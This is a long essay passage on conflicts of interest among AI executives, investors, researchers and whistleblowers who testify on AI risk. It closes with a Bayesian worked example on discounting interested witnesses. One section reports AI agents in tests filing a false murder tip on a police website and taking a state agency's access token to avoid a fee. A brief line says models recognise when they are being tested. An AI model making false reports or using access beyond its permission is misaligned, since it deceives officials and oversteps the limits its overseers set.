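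Huang also attacks the motives of people who raise the alarm, telling CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and claiming that they wanted relief from existing laws (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). The preemption clause in Anthropic's draft bill gives that claim some support, though the draft kept ordinary state liability law.

Huang has also suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms. On 28 September, days after Scribner reported this, Nvidia launched a platform for controlling AI agents, and one of its vice presidents said it could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia can therefore profit from fear of rogue agents if customers respond by buying safety products rather than by training fewer models. This fits Huang's message to governments that safety is "paramount" and mostly a matter for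 engineers. He may well believe it, and many engineers who own no Nvidia shares would agree with at least part of it.

### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Investigators could check Huang's statements about smuggling, though nobody can check his forecast about the end of the world. The US restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from its military. For years Huang and Nvidia said the company's best chips were not being diverted there. On 3 December 2026, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

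Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia products. The dates below come mainly from IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* and, for May 2025, Insider.gr's *Nvidia*.

| Date | Events | Huang's statements and knowledge |
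|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Learned of an investigation "sometime in 2024" |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Told Bloomberg there was no evidence of diversion, and that one of the systems weighed nearly two tons |
| June 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, puts Megaspeed on a no-sale list | Says he found out "sometime later" and cannot recall when |
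| November 2025 | Press reports of smuggling are already public | Told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" |
| December 2025 | Congress considers limits on chip exports | Met the committee's Republicans in private to argue for sales to China |
| December 2026 | The Justice Department is investigating | Acknowledged smuggling under oath |

According to Daily Sabah, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang that Huang had "personally told members of this committee that chip smuggling was not an issue". Ricketts may have meant the private meeting in December 2025, from which Democrats were excluded, but this is unclear from the reports. The two federal false-statement statutes usually don't cover private lobbying visits, so a false assurance given in one could influence legislation with little legal risk to the speaker.

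Huang said Nvidia had obeyed export law and never knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him saying that the leaks happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the matter said the department did not view Nvidia as a target, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

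Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying and asked whether his chips were being diverted in November 2025, when he denied it. He answered that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. "I made statements that were truthful," he said. But Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections by June 2025, so Nvidia could have missed diversion. Huang also told a senator that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", so he may have suspected it before he told the public that Nvidia had found none.

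Lawmakers who had questioned Huang and Teter in private that week said that Huang portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter said he was not in charge of it. If both were sincere, Huang had been reassuring the government about a system that neither man thought he was responsible for. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia now requires customers to use software that tracks its chips. Yet according to WHDH, Huang told senators that the supply chain made it difficult, if not impossible, to know where chips end up. In May 2025 he had said that customers watched themselves carefully.

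Huang had a personal conflict of interest as well. From late 2024 until early 2026, he had an affair with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, which he did not report to Nvidia's board. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese intelligence agency, though prosecutors have brought no public charges against her. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy, gave her no sensitive information and left the Megaspeed account to his business team. None of the public evidence shows that the affair changed what he said about smuggling. But the board could not have managed a conflict it did not know about.

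The hearing was about export risk and has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. It is still relevant because Huang was better placed than almost anyone in the room to find out the facts about Megaspeed, yet his assurances proved unreliable. Those assurances may also have affected policy. Warren said that Huang had lobbied against export limits in the previous year's defence bill and won another year without new restrictions. She is a political opponent, and senators had other reasons to reject the limits, so it is unclear how much he influenced the outcome.

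### Incidents that officials heard about late

An executive can also reassure officials by leaving something out. Amodei, who warns about AI more than almost any other chief executive, attended a gathering with Trump in late September 2026. According to Curi, he did not mention that Anthropic's models had interfered with government websites. Anthropic told US officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews.

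The incidents were minor compared with the Hugging Face attack. On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes another test, in which Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, obtained an access token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic found these cases in a review of test transcripts that it had begun in July.

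The dispute is about what Anthropic knew before the gathering. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, according to the White House, the company discovered the incidents in late September. That could have been days before or after the gathering, and the public record does not show how much Amodei had been told. The White House also dated Anthropic's first contact to 9 October, a day later than Axios did. Philadelphia's police called the whole delay since July "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

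Companies have good reasons to finish a review before reporting, since an early account may be wrong and a public one may help attackers find the weakness. They can still give a short private warning first. European data protection law, for example, normally gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator, and lets them send the details later. The US had no comparable rule for AI incidents in September, and companies found the reporting process unclear. On 9 October the administration said it would require companies to notify affected parties.

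OpenAI faced a similar complaint in Australia. It knew about a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, for weeks before telling the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later testified about the matter. In September OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

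Both companies were calling for regulation around this time. A developer can therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general while playing down the faults of its own products, because general warnings harm it less than admitting a specific fault. Curi reports that regulators wondered whether the companies' habit of publishing bad news on Friday nights was a deliberate tactic before a share sale or the work of inexperienced staff.

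### Claims against SB 1047

Investors' campaign against SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, relied more on exaggerating the bill's burdens than on denying danger. Their most striking claim was that developers could go to jail. In a June 2024 letter, Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, warned that this could happen to developers who merely failed to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been perjury. Legislators removed the perjury provision that August, leaving civil penalties.

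Other critics said the bill would crush start-ups. This objection had some merit for the first draft, which could have covered cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones. It had much less merit after legislators added the $100 million threshold.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill's "kill switch" would harm open-source development because programmers would fear that a model they had built on might be shut down. The final text did not require anyone to disable copies that other people had downloaded. Li had a better argument on liability. A company that released its model openly would still have had to take reasonable care over what others did with modified versions, at least until someone spent $10 million modifying it. A cautious company might have stopped releasing models as a result. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, whose investors included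 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that was one of the bill's main opponents.

OpenAI's Kwon wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any covered developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based. Founders might still have preferred a state with a friendlier reputation, but they could not have escaped the bill's duties without giving up customers in California.

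These claims mixed real drafting problems with consequences that the text did not support. A legislator could have caught the errors by reading the relevant sections, which is much easier than checking a forecast, but few constituents would read them.

### Political spending

Both camps have since put money into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in August 2025, can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It reported raising about $125 million in 2025, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its early targets included Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models and was running for Congress.

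In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta created separate committees for state elections. The $125 million for opponents of state regulation and Anthropic's $20 million cover different periods, and neither is a complete total for the midterms, so they show only that the opponents had an early financial lead.

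Brockman's position is the hardest to interpret. He helped fund a campaign against legislators who wanted stricter state laws, and later signed the November 2026 essay with Altman. These actions are consistent if he believes in the danger but thinks only national rules can deal with it. But a lawmaker who read only the essay would not learn that he had helped fund that campaign.

Money gives both camps influence that doesn't depend on whether their risk claims are right. A candidate who expects a multimillion-dollar campaign against her may soften her view of AI risk without hearing any new evidence.

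Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought the talks risked letting the industry police itself. The companies can therefore sound similarly alarmed even when they want quite different laws.

### David Sacks as investor and official

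David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, advised Trump on AI while remaining a technology investor. US law bars officials from working on particular matters in which they have a financial interest. The government can waive the rule if it decides the interest is too small to affect the integrity of the official's work. Sacks received waivers in 2025 for his cryptocurrency and AI interests, after selling some of his holdings.

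In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks and his venture firm, Craft Ventures, still held at least 449 investments with ties to AI. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself. He said he had followed the ethics rules for part-time officials, sold what ethics officials told him to sell, and lost money by serving. If that is right, he broke no rule, but a waiver permits a conflict of interest without removing it. An official with hundreds of AI investments still gains from light regulation, whichever company does best.

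The best argument for Sacks's appointment is that a person who understands start-ups may give better advice than a lawyer with no experience of them. This resembles Thompson's case of the inventor who helps to test a treatment. But Sacks was helping to decide policy, which calls for more safeguards than giving technical advice. He supported the administration's effort to override state AI laws, which would reduce costs for the kind of companies he invested in.

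Sacks did not always take the reassuring side. In April 2026, after he had left his post, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at hacking. Sacks asked whether this was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine", and then said the cyber danger was "more on the real side", according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026). His concession is more credible than his usual criticism of Anthropic because it went against his politics and his earlier accusations.

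### Whether reassurance gets less scrutiny

The response to Mythos also shows how thoroughly people examine alarming claims. Some experts suspected a marketing ploy, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, evaluated the system and judged it a step up from earlier ones. People who raise alarms also attract personal scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reported that Amodei's critics produced a briefing meant to show him in a bad light before his September dinner with Trump. Senator Bernie Moreno later wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary".

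Huang's assurances about smuggling went much longer without a comparable test. Warren and Senator Jim Banks had warned him of security risks before a trip to China in 2025, and newspapers had reported smuggling, but senators questioned him under oath only after he had lost his job for eleven days over a scandal. They then treated him more harshly than the New York council had treated the developers. They asked about chips and espionage, but not how he had concluded that the chance of catastrophe was zero.

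Part of this imbalance is reasonable, because someone who asks the government to restrict other people's work should have to justify the request more fully than someone who wants no new law. But inaction also harms people if the danger is real. No one has counted how often lawmakers challenge each kind of claim, so these cases suggest a pattern but do not establish it. The pattern may also reverse in a body that is looking for evidence of danger, as the New York council was.

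Some people with no evident financial interest in reassuring the public have reached conclusions similar to Huang's. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will probably spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that drastic policies based on speculative catastrophes could do harm. Their reputations, however, are tied to scepticism about AI hype. The linguist Emily Bender has long dismissed talk of extinction while also criticising the AI industry. She wants companies to face stricter rules on transparency and accountability, nearly the opposite of what most reassuring executives ask for.

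In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%. The superforecasters' low estimate can't be explained by investments in AI companies such as Nvidia, though they underestimated how fast AI would improve at some tasks. Even their estimate gives a regulator good reason to worry, because a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

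## Stakes of researchers, former employees and advocacy groups

Legislators who distrust both the developers and Nvidia can turn to people who are not paid by any large AI company. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited three such people to brief senators of both parties in private, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. No developer was due to speak. The three were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

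These speakers had stakes too. Tegmark's institute aims to reduce the kind of danger he was invited to describe. Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, a leading private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Hinton's stakes are harder to identify.

### Scientists with a public position

Hinton sold his research company to Google in 2013 and worked there for a decade. When he left in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to think about how his words affected Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly, which suggests he did not leave with a grievance.

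Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and already famous when he left Google in 2023, so he had little need of a new career. His known investments, if anything, give him a reason to play down the risks, because he was an early backer of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that strict limits could hurt. His reputation could bias him either way. Warning about neural networks means saying that his life's work may end in disaster, but it also makes that work one of the most consequential inventions in history.

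Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified beside Amodei in July 2023. Russell's research centre at Berkeley had opened in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He had publicly warned about advanced AI before the grant, so it is more likely that his views led to the funding than that the funding influenced his views.

Bengio co-founded Element AI, a start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. His ties to donors who worry about AI became much closer after he testified to the Senate in 2023. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from funders that included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. That money cannot explain his earlier testimony, but it gives him a stake now, because if he came to think the danger was small, he would have to tell his donors and staff that their project was unnecessary.

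Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in May 2023, has a stake in his reputation as a critic of AI. He sold one AI start-up to Uber and co-founded another, but he is best known for arguing, in books and a newsletter, that large language models are unreliable. He gains credibility when models give bad medical advice or spread falsehoods, and would lose it if they became capable enough to threaten humanity. A committee should therefore expect him to favour regulation and doubt that superintelligence is near. It should not treat his support for rules as support for Hinton's warning.

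Yann LeCun has dismissed fears of extinction from AI for years. While he worked at Meta, its open-weight models gave him a financial reason to do so. At the end of 2025 he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up developing an alternative to large language models, and he continued to dismiss those fears. This is a small version of the before-and-after comparison that Bosten and Kleinberg proposed, and it suggests that his Meta salary was not the source of his opinion. But he now has a new stake in it, because his argument that language models will never reach human-level intelligence is a reason to invest in his company as well as a reason not to fear the models.

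Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the California AI safety bill SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the security of AI models. Critics pointed out in 2024 that a law requiring safety audits could bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

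The sale removed his financial stake in Gray Swan but not his post at the centre, and his advice stayed the same. This is consistent with his having believed in the bill all along, although anyone would find it awkward to change position just after such a public gesture. He also advised Musk's company xAI for a token salary of one dollar and no shares, which was still a working relationship of the kind that Thompson's criteria count.

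### Donors and congressional fellows

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, distributes money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows with technical training to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico drew wide attention to the programme in October 2023.

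Critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a donor with strong views on catastrophic risk, was paying fellows who helped write AI policy. Some feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, or favour licensing schemes that suited leading developers. Open Philanthropy also had links to those developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

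Horizon and its funder replied that the programme's purpose is to supply expertise, not to promote a policy agenda, and that the offices direct the fellows' work. Congress lacks technical staff, and without fellows its members might rely more on company lobbyists. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so he no longer stands to gain from them personally.

The reply answers the charge that the donor gives fellows instructions. It is less convincing on selection, because a programme can attract people who share its funder's concerns without asking for their opinions. This is the philanthropic version of the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. A fair test would compare the bills and briefings from offices with and without fellows. It would also need to account for offices' existing interest in catastrophic risk, which may make them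 keener to have a fellow.

The bigger problem for a legislature is that expert witnesses can share a funder. Open Philanthropy has funded Russell's centre, Bengio's LawZero and the Georgetown think tank where Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, works, and it employed Cotra. A committee that heard all four would hear capable people, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than that of four independent witnesses if the funding had affected which researchers became prominent. Donors can influence how often lawmakers hear a claim even if they don't profit from it. Such overlap is not unique to witnesses who are worried about AI, since someone who believed AI was safe would find plenty of backers among investors.

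### Insiders at the Senate in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked in or overseen technology companies gave sworn testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman the year before (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Josh Hawley said that, unlike company executives, they lacked "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture". He was right, but a witness may also have an interest in giving a bleak account.

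| Witness | Experience inside a company | Position at the hearing | What being believed could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023 | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Vindication of the board's attempt to remove Altman |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher at OpenAI for three years | Had resigned in February 2024 | Support for his decision to resign |
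| David Evan Harris | Facebook and Meta, 2018 to 2023 | University of California, Berkeley; adviser to groups working on technology policy | Momentum for the kind of laws he helped draft in California |
| Margaret Mitchell | Researcher at Microsoft and Google | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, speaking for herself | Wider use of model cards, the documentation she helped devise |

These stakes are mostly reputational, and they are milder than a chief executive's. The transcript gives some evidence of how well the witnesses resisted them. Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's testimony about OpenAI's safety precautions and asked her if it was accurate. She had helped remove Altman as chief executive and could easily have accused him of misleading Congress. She answered that the company's work could accurately be described that way, and that the real issue was how much was enough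 and who decided. Harris told the senators that TikTok had been hiring safety staff while other platforms cut theirs, though he expected them to dislike hearing it.

Saunders made more alarming claims. He said AI that could do most economically valuable work might plausibly arrive in as little as three years, and that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He also said that for long periods hundreds of employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. OpenAI's security logs could confirm or refute his claim about the security gaps, which concerns a period when he worked there. His three-year forecast relied on a judgement that many outsiders could make equally well.

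All four witnesses wanted binding rules, and Saunders and Harris praised the framework that the subcommittee's two leaders had proposed. Former employees who had left satisfied with the company's safety work would have had less reason to seek out the committee, and the committee would have had less reason to invite them. Senators therefore learned that some insiders were worried, but not how many of their former colleagues would have agreed.

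### Shares, silence and resignation

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, putting at risk equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the obligation. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

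The agreement limited what lawmakers could learn, even if nobody lied to them. A committee that heard no complaints from OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 could not tell whether they were silent because they were content or because they had signed the agreement. Such terms make public evidence more reassuring, just as a committee's preference for unhappy insiders makes it more alarming.

Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit that publishes forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress, so he now has a career stake in AI risk. That stake cannot explain why he had earlier risked his own money, unless he already expected to do such work.

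Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and quoted him saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still held shares in OpenAI.

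Both of Coxon's stakes therefore gave him a financial reason to stay quiet. He would have received more Anthropic shares if he had kept quiet for eight more weeks, and his OpenAI shares would lose value if lawmakers acted on his warning. At Stanford University in November, he called the OpenAI stake "blood money" but said he was keeping it because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise gives groups that want to slow OpenAI down a financial interest in its value rising.

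He also benefited in ways that are harder to value in money. His post received more than 170 million views, and he testified in New York. He told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit, perhaps on AI safety, and a dramatic resignation is a strong credential in the safety community. He said the attention had surprised him, and AFP's reporter thought it had taken a toll on him.

Pirate Wires later reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that has worked for prominent AI safety figures, had helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances. Coxon had told the Fox News host Bret Baier that he had "not at all" worked with third parties on his campaign. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the evidence was two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview the day after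 he resigned. If the report is correct, his answer was false or at least very narrow, much like Altman's answer about his equity. The report does not show that the firm wrote the warning, and professional help with interviews is ordinary. Pirate Wires is itself connected to the industry through its founder, Mike Solana, who has worked for Founders Fund, a venture firm that invested in OpenAI.

A lawmaker should ask which of Coxon's claims he was well placed to make. He said he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to keep up with competitors but had not seen it do so, so he was not exposing wrongdoing there. He did see at work that models routinely recognise when researchers are testing them. In his most quoted sentence, he said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which a lawmaker can check by asking them. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic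 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

### How insiders come to be heard

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at at least 10%.

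Palisade acknowledged that its interviewees were unrepresentative. It had approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams were overrepresented. It had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. One interviewee, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work at Anthropic and now runs Palisade. Interviews like these can prove that some well-informed employees are very worried, which matters if an executive claims that only outsiders are, but they can't show what the typical employee thinks.

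People who stay and people who resign both have a decision to justify. Nanda said he would quit if he did not believe his work reduced the risk, so he has a reason to believe that it does. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon had considered moving to a safety role but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". He had also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that resigning was right. It is normal to take advice from friends who have made the same choice, but such advice is also one way a small network comes to supply many of the insiders whom lawmakers hear.

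### Whether a belief can be a conflict of interest

Several of these people have strong convictions but little money at stake. Medical ethicists disagree about whether conviction should count against an adviser. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* opens with a Scottish case from 2005, in which a smoker's family lost a suit against Imperial Tobacco. The judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the unpaid scientists on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the subject and were right that smoking causes lung cancer.

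Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict of interest. First, a person must in theory be able to remove it. An investigator can sell her shares, for example, but cannot undo her training. Second, it must bias people in a consistent direction. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when a sponsor promotes one point of view across a whole field.

Bero and Grundy's first test, whether a person can give up the interest, works well for AI. Hendrycks could sell his shares in Gray Swan, but Hinton cannot simply give up his opinion of neural networks. The other two tests, whether the interest favours a consistent view and whether its influence is broad, are less helpful. A developer's money can favour either alarm or reassurance, while the director of a group that wants to ban superintelligence has predictable views on it. Philanthropy also has the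 broad reach that Bero and Grundy associate with corporate sponsors. A grant to a think tank meets all three tests, since the recipient can decline it, the donor has a consistent view and the money spreads that view. By these criteria, a grant from a billionaire worried about AI should be treated much like one from a developer, but the billionaire's belief should not be treated the same way.

Some people count non-financial interests as conflicts too. *Understanding “interests”* cites growing evidence that these conflicts cause problems, though it acknowledges that researchers have studied them less than financial ones. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes the legal scholar Marc Rodwin's proposal to look for "conflicting loyalties", such as allegiance to a viewpoint, as well as financial incentives. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes the code used by Britain's National Institute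 for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for doctors. The code covers people who have publicly expressed a clear opinion that others could reasonably see as prejudicial, and people who hold office in an advocacy group with a direct interest.

Research on psychotherapy supports the opponents. Thomas Munder and colleagues reviewed 30 meta-analyses in 2013 and found a moderate correlation, about 0.26, between researchers' loyalty to a therapy and how well it performed in their studies. Some of that correlation may arise because researchers become loyal to therapies that work. For AI, the finding suggests that scientists who have spent years predicting catastrophe, or mocking the prediction, will tend to read an ambiguous test result as support for their view.

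The best argument against excluding experts for their beliefs comes from the US Food and Drug Administration. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of the agency's advisory committees that had removed experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every removal was followed by a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had been removed for supporting a product. The same could happen with AI if officials treated a record of warnings as bias but not a record of optimism. A rule that applied equally to both camps would exclude both Russell and LeCun, and leave a panel of people who had not thought about the subject enough to have a view.

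A committee can hear a witness with strong beliefs about AI risk, because other witnesses can answer her. It should be more careful about giving her sole charge of a report that others will treat as neutral, or a vote on grants to her own organisation. For grant panels, Bero and Grundy suggest that members write statements of their positions, that organisers use these to choose people with contrasting opinions, and that fewer than half of the members have financial conflicts. A legislature could use most of this for an advisory panel on catastrophic AI risk, but it would have to count salaries from campaign groups as financial conflicts too, or the limit would apply to only one side's money.

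### Whether opinions follow employers

If stakes determined opinions about AI risk, researchers at companies and universities should give different answers to the same question. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers since 2016, has the most useful data. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited authors from six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

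Asked the general question about risk, researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% in the previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

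Neither Portfolio's summary nor the notice accompanying AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* breaks down these answers by employer. The survey still offers indirect evidence. AI Impacts thinks staff of frontier developers are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. Worry is therefore common in a group that includes few of the people who would gain most from regulatory capture or a share sale, though many respondents may have weaker ties to industry.

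Only about one in ten of those invited responded. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, not the 51% found among respondents. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. Even with a strong response bias, a substantial minority would still take the danger seriously, but they could easily fall short of a majority.

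Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range before the event began, while researchers in the earlier AI Impacts survey gave 5%. The questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk on existential risk.

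AI Impacts has its own view on AI risk. Its blog includes a post meant to explain why AI is a "doom-risk", and Open Philanthropy has been among its funders. This does not change the answers respondents gave to its survey, and earlier rounds used the same wording, but it is a reason to read the question closely. The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so the answers do not show what chance researchers gave to extinction alone.

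The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of AI experts in the United States found that those at universities were less confident than those at private companies that business would develop AI responsibly. The difference is in the direction one would expect from the two groups' financial stakes, but it concerns trust in companies, and someone can distrust companies without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

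AI Impacts could answer the question more directly if it recorded where respondents worked. If one in twenty of the 1,489 respondents worked for a frontier developer, there would be about 75. A gap of roughly 12 percentage points between them and the other respondents, in the share giving a risk of 10% or more, would then be distinguishable from chance. A smaller gap would probably go undetected, so finding no difference would not rule out employer influence.

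## How far to discount a claim from an interested witness

Without a measure of how far employers and donors influence what experts say about AI risk, a legislator can't look up the right discount for a developer's chief executive or the head of a campaign group. She can still work out how a discount ought to behave by using Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising an estimate in light of new evidence. Its simplest form is:

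posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener would give that the risk is serious before the witness speaks, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the witness's statement is if the risk is serious than if it is not. A stake affects the calculation only through this ratio. If the witness would say the same thing whether or not the risk is serious, the ratio is 1 and the listener's odds should not change.

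### What a warning is worth

Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI poses a risk serious enough to justify a strict law. A disinterested expert would warn her with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8, so a warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

Now suppose the witness profits from alarm. She would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not, so the ratio is only 1.5 and the estimate rises to 14%. She is slightly more likely than the disinterested expert to warn of a serious risk, but her warning is much weaker evidence because she would often give it even if the risk were not serious.

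In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases that look alike to the legislator, 100 involve a serious risk. The witness who profits from alarm warns in 90 of those 100 and in 540 of the other 900, so only 90 of her 630 warnings, or 14%, are correct. She stays calm in the remaining 370 cases, of which 10 involve a serious risk. If she does not warn, the legislator's estimate of the chance of a serious risk should fall from 10% to 2.7%.

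A warning raises the legislator's estimate from 10% to 14.3%, and the absence of one lowers it to 2.7%. The witness warns 63% of the time, and 63% of 14.3% plus 37% of 2.7% is the legislator's original 10%. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* makes the same point about car advertisements, that anyone who expects one to make them like the car more, on average, is biased. A legislator who becomes more worried each time a safety group warns her should become less worried when the group looks at a new model and raises no objection.

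A witness's silence counts as evidence only if the witness had a real opportunity to speak. If nobody asked an expert about biological weapons, the expert's silence about them doesn't suggest that the risk is low.

### Why direction comes before size

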